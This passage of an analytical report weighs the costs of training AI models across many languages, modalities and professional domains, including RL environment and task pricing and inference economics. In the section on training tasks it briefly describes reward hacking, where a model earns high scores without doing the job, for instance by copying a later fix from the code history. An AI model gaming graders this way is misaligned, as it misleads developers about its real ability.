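Here *L*∞ is the loss that no amount of training removes, and *D* is the number of tokens per language. The fit gave φ = 0.11, so the penalty for limited model size rises slowly as more languages share the same parameters. It gave ψ = −0.04, so the penalty for limited data falls slightly, because training on one language helps with others.

To add languages without making the model worse at any of them, the developer has to keep both penalties constant. In a summary of the work, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) report that doubling the number of languages takes 1.18 times as many parameters and 1.66 times as many tokens in total, which leaves each language with 83% of the tokens it had before. Compute grows with the product of parameters and tokens, so it rises by a factor of 1.96, and γ is 0.97.

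That exponent, γ, has three parts. Each new language brings its own data, which contributes 1. The extra parameters add about 0.24, and transfer subtracts about 0.27. The last two nearly cancel, so a small error in either could put γ above 1.

By this law, a model for ten languages needs 1.7 times the parameters, 5.4 times the tokens and 9.3 times the compute of a model for one language. If a model for one language costs $100 million to train, a shared model for all ten costs about $930 million, and ten separate models cost $1 billion. The shared model saves much more memory, because the ten separate models together have almost six times as many parameters. However, a dense shared model needs 1.7 times as much computation per token as a model trained only on the language of the request.

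Longpre and colleagues also compared languages in pairs, with slightly less favourable results. They trained models of 2 billion parameters on two languages in equal parts and counted the tokens needed to match a model trained on 42 billion tokens of one language. If the languages neither helped nor hindered each other, the two-language model would need twice as many. By their scoring formula, it needed 2.23 times as many on average when the languages shared a script and 2.39 times when they did not. They measured fewer than 100 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training runs. The scores improved with model size, as Aghajanyan's results would suggest.

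The choice of languages matters too. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and French for 16. Help often went only one way, and the benefit in one direction barely predicted the benefit in the other. A developer adding Portuguese to a model that already covers Spanish should therefore need fewer extra resources than average, while one adding an unrelated language in a new script should need more.

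### Large languages and small ones

The γ of 0.97 supports the premise about domains, but mainly because every language in the experiment got the same amount of data. Developers rarely divide their data evenly. Longpre and colleagues point out that only 8% of the tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3 were in languages other than English. Adding a language with a small share of the data costs much less than adding one with as much data as English.

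In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used uneven shares. Starting from a model of 50 languages, they calculated how much more compute a model needed to cover 200 without harming the first 50. The answer depended on how they defined harm. The table compares their results with the doubling in *ATLAS*, and its last column extends each exponent to a tenfold increase in languages.

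| What the developer preserves | Growth in languages | Growth in compute | γ | Compute for ten times the languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The quality of every language, with equal data for all (Longpre and colleagues) | 2 times | 1.96 times | 0.97 | 9.3 times |
| The number of tokens for each original language (Dag and colleagues) | 4 times | 1.75 times | 0.40 | 2.5 times |
| The average quality of the original languages (Dag and colleagues) | 4 times | 1.92 times | 0.47 | 3.0 times |
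| The quality of each original language (Dag and colleagues) | 4 times | 2.32 times | 0.61 | 4.0 times |

Dag and colleagues found lower exponents partly because they set no quality standard for the 150 new languages. Their exponents measure the cost of making a model broader without harming what it already does, whereas the formula for *C*(*K*) requires equal quality everywhere. The lower figures are probably more relevant to a company with a strong English model and customers in many countries, while the higher one fits a government that wants its own language served as well as English.

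With 1.92 times the compute, the model did as well as before on the original 50 languages on average, but it did worse on 32 of them. The figure of 2.32 comes from the configurations the team tried, so another configuration may need less compute. All of these models were very small. The starting run took 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, so the last column of the table is only a rough guide to what a leading developer would pay.

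### Adding images and sound

Adding images to a text model also took much less extra compute than training a second model would. For *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent trained mixture-of-experts models on 250 billion text tokens and up to 75 billion tokens from images and their accompanying text. They estimated how much compute a model trained on both text and images needed to predict text as well as a text-only model did.

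Adding 10 image-and-text tokens for every 100 of plain text raised total compute by 4.7%. Adding 20 raised it by 9.8%, and adding 30 raised it by 16.9%. Compute rose by less than the number of tokens added because the models needed less plain-text training to reach the same quality, about 10% less compute at the highest ratio. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks were about the same with and without images, and the models trained on both did better on spatial puzzles written as text.

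*More Than Seeing* (2026) describes similar experiments on models with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. Visual content hardly changed how well the models learned from pure text, but it helped them learn from documents that combine text and pictures. This advantage grew with compute.

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, found more interference. They ran 268 experiments on text, images and audio, with mixture-of-experts models of up to 8.3 billion parameters in total. Their formula replaces the number of tokens in a domain with an effective number:

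effective tokens = actual tokens × e^(*vh*),

where *h* is the share of the other domain in the training mix and *v* measures its effect. For the effect of images on text, *v* is −0.558. If a developer adds 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens, the text is worth only about 950 billion. A second term reduces the effective number of parameters in the same way.

Based on these two terms, a developer who adds one image token for every ten text tokens needs about 5% more text and 4% more parameters to keep text prediction as good as before. Together with the image tokens, these additions raise total compute by about 20%, four times the increase Wu and colleagues found for the same ratio. On a $160 million run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a 20% increase adds about $32 million, compared with about $8 million under Wu and colleagues' estimate.

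The models learned different things, which may explain part of the gap. Wu and colleagues tested their models on understanding images, while Khandelwal and colleagues' models also learned to generate them. When Khandelwal and colleagues fitted the two skills separately, text helped with understanding images and interfered with generating them. They did not separate the skills when measuring the effect of images on text, so this explanation remains a guess.

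Images also interfered strongly with audio, but audio had no reliable effect on text or images. Audio suffered most from sharing parameters as well. A domain that supplied a tenth of the training tokens had the equivalent of 66% of the model's parameters if it was text, 47% if it was images and only 19% if it was audio. Adding audio to a model therefore does little harm to its performance on text and images, but the shared model needs many more parameters than an audio-only model to do equally well on audio.

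For example, the team calculated that the best mix for a model of 120 billion parameters and a budget of 15 trillion tokens, with all three kinds of data equally important, was 9.7 trillion tokens of text, 2.6 trillion of images and about 2.65 trillion of audio, counting repeats. Keeping all 15 trillion tokens of text and adding the same amounts of images and audio would mean processing about 20 trillion tokens, or 35% more. Repairing the interference would add to the compute required. Even so, training on three domains would take far less than three times as much compute as training on one.

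Extra compute also seems to reduce loss at about the same rate when a model trains on mixed data. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that the loss of models trained on images and text falls as *C*^−0.049, where *C* is training compute, and gives *C*^−0.048 for GPT-3. Ten times the compute thus reduces the loss by about 11% in both cases. The first exponent is based on 457 models, according to *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026). Because the exponents are so close, a tenfold increase in compute should be no less worthwhile when a developer adds images, but the exponents don't measure the initial cost of adding them.

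How much data each domain needs is less settled. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) describes vision as far more data-hungry than language, but the fit by Khandelwal and colleagues gives images and text the same balance between parameters and data. The older and newer fits also disagree about the effect of model size. Aghajanyan's fit implies that ten times the parameters cuts the size penalty by 26% for images and 57% for code, while Khandelwal's implies a 68% cut for images. The two teams used different programs to turn images into tokens, which probably affects the exponents a good deal. Estimators should not apply an image exponent from one design to another.

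Another weakness, identified in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, is that several earlier studies changed the mixture by adding plain text to a collection of captioned images. This lowered the share of captioned images and increased the total data at the same time, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

### Shared skills, separate facts

Different domains require some of the same skills. A model that learns to follow an argument in English can use much of the same computation to follow one in French or in a legal contract. The developer pays to train these shared skills only once, which would explain transfer. Each domain also adds specialized skills, which all have to fit into a limited number of parameters, and this would explain interference.

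Facts overlap much less across domains. Knowing German case law doesn't help a model remember the properties of proteins. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that a language model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, if it sees each fact often enough during training. At that rate, if the facts of one domain took up 100 billion bits, for example, they would fill 50 billion parameters, and ten such domains with no facts in common would fill 500 billion.

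That would mean ten times as much arithmetic per token in a dense network. A mixture of experts avoids most of this increase because the new facts can go into added experts. Memory would grow from 100 gigabytes to a terabyte at 16 bits per parameter, however. This assumes that parameters spread over many experts hold facts about as well as those in a dense network.

Dag and colleagues tested directly whether experts reduce interference. They trained 64 combinations of model size, number of experts and number of languages, with 93 million to 590 million active parameters. They then compared models trained on 12 languages with models trained on 200, using the same 12 languages, after training on the same number of tokens in each. The 200-language models had a higher loss, and the gap shrank as the number of experts increased.

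| Experts per layer | Extra loss from covering 200 languages instead of 12 |
|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 0.080 |
| 4 | 0.065 |
| 16 | 0.032 |
| 32 | 0.014 |

With 32 experts, the gap was 83% smaller than in a dense model with the same arithmetic per token. In repeat runs at one model size, the reduction ranged from 66% to 84%. On text from outside the training collection, it was only 20% to 62%. On two tests of common sense, the experts helped the 200-language models less than they did the 12-language models. The experts reduce interference in prediction, but some of that gain may not carry over to the tasks users care about.

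In the largest of these models, broad coverage helped at first and began to hurt only later in training. With 32 experts, this change came after about 2.7 times as much compute. This fits the idea that a model has room for every language until it has learned enough to fill its parameters. Small models are often trained on far more text than they need, to reduce running costs. Interference may therefore harm such a model more than a larger one with the same training compute.

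Reports differ on what the experts do inside the network. *Beyond Language Modeling* reports that they specialize in images or text without any instruction. Khandelwal and colleagues found no such separation in their models, and suggest that the different kinds of data interfere because they use the same experts. If they are right, reserving some experts for each kind of data might reduce the interference, but it would also give up some transfer.

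### Finding the right mixture

The developer of a shared model has to decide how much of each domain to include, a decision that separate models do not require. This choice can matter as much as the amount of data. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) compares existing models on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks. A single exponent for the number of training tokens explained only 17% of the variation in their results, because models with equal amounts of data had trained on different mixtures. The benefit of ten times more data can therefore vary widely with the mixture.

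*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that trying every mixture of domains at full size would be far too expensive. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) proposes a cheaper method. The developer trains small models on various mixtures, fits a law that predicts loss partly from each domain's share, and calculates the shares that minimize the predicted loss. The study then used shares found this way to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens.

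For multimodal data, the study compared two forms of the law, one in which the best mixture is the same for every model and one in which it changes with model size. Both predicted the results about equally well. If the first, simpler form holds for leading models, a developer can choose the mixture using small models, and the cost of choosing it need not grow with the final run.

Researchers still disagree about whether the effect of a data mixture depends on the model's size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) presents evidence that the proportions in which a model divides its parameters among domains change as it grows. If so, a mixture's effect does depend on size, and the developer needs tests at several sizes to find the trend. These tests are still much smaller than the final run, so they should cost far less than training a separate model for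 each domain.

### Domains with little data

Most of this evidence comes from languages, images and speech, for which data is abundant. The cost formula can mislead for robot control and specialized professional work, where data is scarcer, because it includes only the cost of computation and not the cost of obtaining data.

Adding a domain with little written material takes little extra computation. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) finds that a model can go over a small collection many times if the rest of its training data are varied. In one experiment, the best number of passes under the fitted law was 35 for a collection of encyclopedia articles and 17 for one of scientific papers. If a profession has a billion tokens of good written material, 35 passes would add 35 billion tokens. Qwen3's training used 36 trillion, so adding the profession would raise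 the compute by about 0.1%.

Images and audio seem to lose value faster with repetition. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a third pass over the same images is worth 23% as much as new images, and a third pass over the same audio is worth 43% as much as new audio. They mention other recent work in which mixtures of experts overfitted repeated text sooner than dense models did, so the design of the network may be part of the cause.

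Much professional skill consists of judgements that no one writes down, and more passes over the existing data cannot supply them. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) is one of the few attempts to fit a transfer law to a specialized field. It gives each type of scan its own exponent and estimates how much each type helps with the others. But its transfer coefficients can only lie between 0 and 1, so the formula cannot represent interference. It can help a developer choose which scans to collect, but it cannot rule out that adding a new type makes the model worse at another.

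In robotics, people have to produce much of the data by hand. DeepMind's RoboCat learned 253 manipulation tasks. For each real-world task added by further training, people recorded 100 to 1,000 demonstrations by operating the robot remotely, according to *RoboCat* (2023). The model could then practise and generate more data for its next version, which reduced but did not eliminate the human work.

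A later agent started from a model already trained on text and images. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) reports that the agent matched or beat many specialist systems at manipulation, navigation, video games and operating software. In a simulated test of fetching objects in unfamiliar rooms, it succeeded 83% of the time. This is good evidence that transfer extends to physical tasks. But training on demonstrations alone left the agent poor at recovering from its mistakes because the demonstrations were not varied enough. This is one reason to add reinforcement learning.

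At RoboCat's rate of 100 to 1,000 demonstrations per task, a thousand new tasks would take between 100,000 and a million demonstrations. The price of computation has been falling by about a third each year, but the pay of the people who operate the robots has not been falling.

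## What it costs to add skills after pretraining

When a developer adds a language or a profession to pretraining, much of the text already exists, and the main expense is the computation to train on it. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a model can attempt repeatedly and a way to score each attempt, and these rarely exist beforehand. To train a model to file expense reports, for example, a developer has to build or buy an imitation of the accounting software, write the tasks, and decide what counts as completing them correctly, in addition to paying for the computation.

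For *K* domains, the bill is roughly

cost = *K* × [*E* + *n* × (*p* + *a* × *c*)],

where *E* is the price of the simulated software for one domain, *n* is the number of tasks, *p* is the price of making one task and the means of scoring it, *a* is the number of attempts the model makes at each task, and *c* is the computation for one attempt. Better chips lower only *c*.

### One training cycle and its costs

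The best public evidence on prices comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and the start-ups that supply them. In one of their examples, a model has to use an imitation of Excel to turn raw sales data into a table of revenue by region.

An environment is a simulated setting together with the actions the model can take in it. SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train its ChatGPT Agent. A faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000, according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees. One copy of an office program may be used for hundreds of tasks. In programming, the environment is often a snapshot of a company's code with a bug in it. Each snapshot is cheap to set up but can usually be used for only one task, and ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*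 reports that vendors spend heavily on the code.

Each task consists of an instruction and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores the result. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. Much of that money pays for experts in the field and for checking their work. Buyers worry most about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the job, for instance by finding the programmers' own later fix in the code's history. Few graders prevent this at first, so their makers revise them many times.

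Then the model attempts the task, often dozens of times, and the developer pays for the computation. Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, estimates in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that an attempt at a demanding task uses about 100,000 tokens, and expects that number to rise fivefold within a year. At $15 per million tokens, the price of xAI's Grok 4 at the time, an attempt of 500,000 tokens would cost $7.50. Barber and Denain quote Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 of computation per task, which would pay for 320 such attempts.

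That estimate uses the price customers pay, but a developer can run its own model for much less. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026. At the same margin, the 320 attempts would cost the developer $360. The higher figure still matters if the developer is short of chips, because the developer could have sold that computation to customers.

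Scoring costs almost nothing when the grader runs software tests, and more when another model has to evaluate each attempt. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the model more likely to produce attempts like the better ones.

Tasks also become less useful as a model improves, because it learns from a task only if some attempts succeed and others fail. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3% at the start, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%. To keep training the model, the developer needs harder tasks and pays *p* again.

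### How much more training buys

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how performance grows with the computation spent on reinforcement learning. They used more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, worth about $1.2 million at $3 an hour. Most of their runs trained a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They then tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training. The pass rate, or share of attempts that succeeded, followed an S-shaped curve:

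*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*).

*R*₀ is the pass rate before training, *R* is the pass rate after computation *C*, and *A* is the ceiling *R* approaches. *C*_mid is the computation needed for half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

Khatri and colleagues found that *B* is about 2 for their best method. At *B* = 2, three times *C*_mid achieves 90% of the possible gain and ten times achieves 99%, so another tenfold increase adds less than 1%. Pretraining approaches its limit far more slowly, because each tenfold increase in compute removes only about a third of the reducible loss.

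The best method had a ceiling of 0.61, give or take 0.02 across three repeated runs. Khatri and colleagues also trained one model for 100,000 chip-hours, worth about $300,000. They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and it correctly predicted the second half. A developer can therefore tell partway through a run whether the rest is worth paying for. Early scores alone can mislead, because some methods that did better on small budgets had lower ceilings.

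A ceiling is specific to one model, one set of tasks and one method. Computing the network's last layer at higher precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Letting the model reason for longer also raised it but slowed early progress. A bigger model helped most, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. A developer close to the ceiling will usually do better to spend the next dollar on pretraining or new tasks than on more attempts at the old ones.

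The study provides little information about office work. In a single run on mathematics and programming together, each subject followed its own smooth curve, but Khatri and colleagues call that result preliminary.

Developers have rapidly increased the computation they use for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with 100,000 H800 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, 3.75% of what it had used for pretraining. OpenAI used more than ten times as much computation on reinforcement learning for o3 as for its predecessor, o1. Toby Ord has argued that such increases bring poor returns. In reply, an article from Epoch AI accepts that when a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer, letting it do so is often more efficient than training it further. But there is little data on how returns scale, methods have probably improved since o3, and reinforcement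 learning can also teach a model tasks that it could not do before, however long it thought.

### Whether skill carries over

If practice in one domain improved all the others, a developer would need to buy tasks in only a few domains. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested this with tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (predicting what a piece of code will do). They trained one copy of a model per domain, each on 3,000 tasks from that domain, and another copy on all 18,000 tasks, then tested every copy on every domain. Results were similar for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

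Training the model on other domains improved its performance in mathematics, programming and science. Its performance in logic, tables and simulation barely improved unless it trained on tasks from those areas. Cheng and colleagues suspect that pretraining had already covered the first three subjects heavily, so training of almost any kind brought out abilities the model already had. Even in those subjects, training on other domains helped mainly on easy tests, and much less on competition mathematics and harder programming problems.

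The copy trained on all six domains did about as well in each as that domain's specialist, and sometimes better, so these six domains interfered little with one another. Training a single copy lets the developer keep one set of parameters instead of six, but it doesn't reduce the cost of the tasks, because the mixed run used the same 3,000 tasks per domain as the separate runs.

Cheng and colleagues then trained models of the same two sizes on their full collection of 92,000 tasks. The table compares the percentage scores of their 32-billion-parameter model with those of two others that started from the same pretrained network but were then trained mainly on mathematics.

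| Test | Six domains | Open-Reasoner-Zero (mathematics) | SimpleRL (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 34.9 | 47.5 | 27.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 50.6 | 55.7 | 46.5 |
| Short programming tasks (HumanEval) | 90.9 | 84.3 | 81.3 |
| Questions about tables (HiTab) | 82.0 | 63.3 | 69.0 |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 45.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The logic puzzles are the clearest case of a skill that training on mathematics did not produce. Open-Reasoner-Zero's lead in mathematics hints that broader training weakens performance in that subject, but the three models were trained on different amounts of different data, so the comparison can't settle whether it does.

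Choosing the tasks is also difficult. When Cheng's team trained a smaller model only on the harder mathematics problems, its AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on short programming tasks fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Of the candidate science questions that had passed the earlier checks, 89% were too easy, apparently faulty or unlikely to teach the model much.

The computation was cheap. Training the 32-billion-parameter model took 160 chips about three days, which comes to $23,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The team got most of its tasks from public collections. Commissioning 92,000 tasks at even $200 each would have cost $18 million, 800 times as much as the training computation, though most of these were short questions, simpler than the tasks vendors sell.

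There is less evidence about agents that use software. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) notes that earlier studies of skill transfer trained models on one domain and without tools. A start-up founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make, but that training on them transfers poorly to other abilities. Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which sells training data, similarly said that some skill transfers, but with "fundamental limitations" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Sellers of training data have an interest in saying this, but it agrees with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

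### Ten, a hundred and a thousand domains

Suppose each new domain needs one software environment and 3,000 tasks, the number in Cheng's single-domain runs. If each task costs $200 and the environment costs $20,000, a domain costs $620,000. At $1,000 per task and $100,000 for the environment, the total is $3.1 million, and at $2,000 per task and $300,000 for the environment, it is $6.3 million. These totals exclude the cost of computation.

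| Domains | Cheap tasks | Mid-priced tasks | Expensive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $6.2 million | $31 million | $63 million |
| 100 | $62 million | $310 million | $630 million |
| 1,000 | $620 million | $3.1 billion | $6.3 billion |

Adding ten domains costs little compared with a $1 billion final training run, at any of these task prices. Adding a hundred domains with mid-priced tasks costs almost a third as much as the run. Building tasks starts to cost more than the run at about 160 domains if the tasks are expensive, 320 if they are mid-priced and 1,600 if they are cheap. The weakest assumption is that each domain needs 3,000 tasks. If a domain needed only 300, building mid-priced tasks would not cost more than the run until 2,500 domains.

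Attempting those tasks also takes computation. For 3,000 tasks, this costs $1.1 million per domain if a developer counts only its own running costs ($360 a task), or $7.2 million if it counts the sales it gives up ($2,400 a task). At the lower figure, mid-priced tasks cost more to build than to train on, but at the higher figure, training costs more than building even expensive tasks. Mechanize uses the higher figure to argue against buying cheap tasks, because a bad task wastes computation worth far more than the savings on its price. Mechanize sells expensive tasks and so benefits from this argument, but the argument is sound if the computation costs that much.

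Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive tasks cost four to five times as much as tasks the seller can offer to several laboratories. If the mid-priced figure is for shared tasks, a developer that buys only exclusive ones would spend $1 billion on 65 to 80 domains.

Actual budgets would not yet cover a thousand domains at the middle or higher prices. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, enough for about 320 mid-priced domains. Tom's Hardware estimates from Anthropic's stock-market filing that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on computation for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic spent at the rate it had discussed, it spent about $500 million on environments in those six months, equal to 8% of that computation spending.

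EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes report that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. That figure covers all the firms' services, and nobody has published a separate estimate for environments.

So far, computation is the larger cost for the biggest developers. But computation keeps getting cheaper while expert labour does not, and every generation of models uses up some of the old tasks. Tasks should therefore account for a growing share of the cost, unless skill carries over better than it did in Cheng's experiments or models learn to write good tasks themselves.

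### General ability and uneven scores

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, which looks like evidence that skill is general. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, using a measure that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two programming tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found the same pattern in other data, with positive correlations for all 28 pairs among eight benchmarks.

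Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019, so two tests can agree even if they have little else in common. Epoch AI warns that its values depend on the range of release dates and that some pairs of benchmarks shared as few as five models.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. A single factor accounts for about half the variation in scores across models. Models may have one underlying ability, so that improving it raises every score, or they may have many separate abilities that developers all work on because customers want them. Both explanations would produce the same correlations, but the costs would differ greatly, because in the second case "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark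 must be paid for."

A second, much weaker factor in the same data slightly favours the second explanation. Models that scored high on it were good at using software to carry out tasks and poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, but this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. The factor was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI does not treat it as strong evidence. Experiments such as Cheng's are more informative about cost, because the researchers controlled which tasks each model was trained on.

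In a more recent example, GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score in September 2026 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, at 166 against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also put Fable 5.1 ahead as a programming agent, by 70 to 67. The overall ranking depends on the mix of tests. On Artificial Analysis' general index, Fable 5.1 led by five points and Astra only tied with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

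These gaps are small. Astra was still strong at programming, beating GPT-5.6 Sol by two points on Artificial Analysis' programming index. OpenAI's largest training run improved results in both subjects but didn't give the company the lead in both. A buyer might hardly notice the difference, but a developer that wants to be first in every domain probably has to pay for each one.

### Work that is hard to grade

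All the prices so far assume that someone can write a grader. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI to build training datasets, argues in The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* that this isn't possible for most work. An observer may see that an experienced manager handled a negotiation well but still not know how to score the many other ways of handling it, because nobody saw how those would have turned out. Ho expects laboratories to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data in the coming years, which would benefit Ho's own business.

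Adam Hunt, a Cambridge researcher, suspects that models are becoming specialists, improving at programming and mathematics while their simple logic and writing stall or decline. Hunt is only about 40% confident in this view.

Having people grade the attempts would be slow and expensive. If experts earned $100 an hour and spent 15 minutes on each attempt, grading 320 attempts at one task would cost $8,000, and doing the same for 3,000 tasks would cost $24 million.

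Developers usually pay for an expert's judgement once and let a model apply it. ChinaTalk describes how a vendor might hire management consultants and designers to write a rubric, a list of scoring criteria, for slide presentations. The developer's model then makes thousands of presentations and learns from the scores. Cheng and colleagues used a simpler method for science, where answers vary in wording. They had a small model of 1.5 billion parameters judge whether each answer matched the reference. Other researchers are trying to replace the separate grader with scores taken from the model's own internal signals.

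A rubric makes it possible to train a model on open-ended work, but only as far as the criteria capture what makes the work good. Even in programming, an engineer would prefer some solutions that pass the tests over others because of their design. The more a grader leaves out, the more a model can earn points without doing good work, so open-ended domains need more expert time and more rounds of checking.

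A developer can also skip grading and train the model to imitate good examples. Barber and Denain report that laboratories do this when good examples are easy to produce and reliable graders are not. Imitation needs only one successful attempt per task, but Ho's objection still applies because the model never learns which alternatives would have been worse.

Recent test results are consistent with the view that models do better on work that can be graded, but they don't prove it. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles with definite solutions, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own supporting software and 62.7% with the standard setup, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The organizers cautioned that closed puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of real work. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested models in eleven valuable fields,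 including law, finance and chip design, and the best model scored 12%. But they designed the test to be very hard and included software engineering, where graders are plentiful, so the low score may reflect difficulty as much as any shortage of graders.

A cost estimate should place hard-to-grade domains at the high end of the range or above it. Many office tasks belong lower because software can check the result, as it can when a report is filed or a customer record is updated. The people Barber and Denain interviewed expected laboratories to buy many more tasks of this kind.

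## What it costs to run several large models in real time

The cost of running a model depends on its size and how quickly it has to answer. Fast answers cost more per token than slow ones.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A network first reads the prompt, processing all the tokens together, and then writes the answer one token at a time. In both stages, each token takes the usual 2 FLOP per active parameter, or 66 billion FLOP for A.X K2. An H800 at 35% utilization could do the arithmetic for 19 million tokens in an hour, at about 11 cents per million tokens. Anthropic charges $25 per million tokens written by Claude Opus 5, according to the cloud company DoiT, so arithmetic accounts for very little of the price.

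When a model writes text, moving data out of memory takes much longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the memory read time for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, on a cabinet of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The model takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, and the cabinet's memory delivers 576 terabytes a second, so reading all the parameters once takes 0.87 milliseconds.

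The chips fetch the parameters only once to read a prompt of 8,000 tokens, because each parameter serves all 8,000. They fetch them 1,000 times to write 1,000 tokens, because the network can't start on a token until it has the one before. Those 1,000 fetches take 868 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one user's answer takes less than one millisecond, so with a single user the processors spend almost all their time waiting for memory.

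The chips also have to keep each user's context in memory. The network stores intermediate results, known as the KV cache, for every token it has read or written, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation at each step. Kimi K2.6 compresses this cache, which still takes up about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, or 35 kilobytes per token. A context of 262,000 tokens takes up 9 gigabytes, so 55 users with contexts that long need as much memory as the model itself. The chips must also read a user's entire cache to write each new token.

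Epoch AI corrected its model against 111 measured runs of a closely related version, Kimi K2.5. The chips achieved 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, and communication and other overheads added 5 milliseconds per token. Epoch AI then estimated how fast all 3.5 million Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate tokens if each user received at least 35 tokens a second. The last column below is based on a price of $3 an hour for each chip.

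| Prompt for each 1,000 tokens written | Tokens written per second, all chips | Chip cost per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | $0.14 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | $0.48 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | $5.76 |

A prompt 16 times as long makes each written token 40 times as expensive. The table assumes the network reads every prompt from scratch, which AI agents seldom require. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools and returning to the same growing record at each one. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, more than 85% of the tokens agents use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, come from stored prompts. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) put the share above 95% for long agent sessions. Reusing stored results saves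 the arithmetic of rereading the prompt, but the results still take up scarce memory.

### How a deadline limits sharing

Chips can serve many users with each fetch of the parameters. In Epoch AI's model, a cabinet's output rises with each added user up to about 870 users for prompts of 8,000 tokens, or 130 for prompts of 25,000. Beyond that, arithmetic speed limits output, so adding users only slows everyone's answers.

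A batch can be too slow for its users long before it reaches that size, because the chips must read every user's stored context and do every user's arithmetic before anyone in the batch gets their next token. Users who can wait until morning for their results can share the chips with hundreds of others. A voice assistant or a robot has to respond within a fraction of a second, so fewer users can share the chips and each pays more.

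Suppose a system uses three networks, each on eight chips, and each chip costs $3 an hour. The 24 chips cost $72 an hour. One user would have to pay all of it, while 100 simultaneous users would pay 72 cents an hour each.

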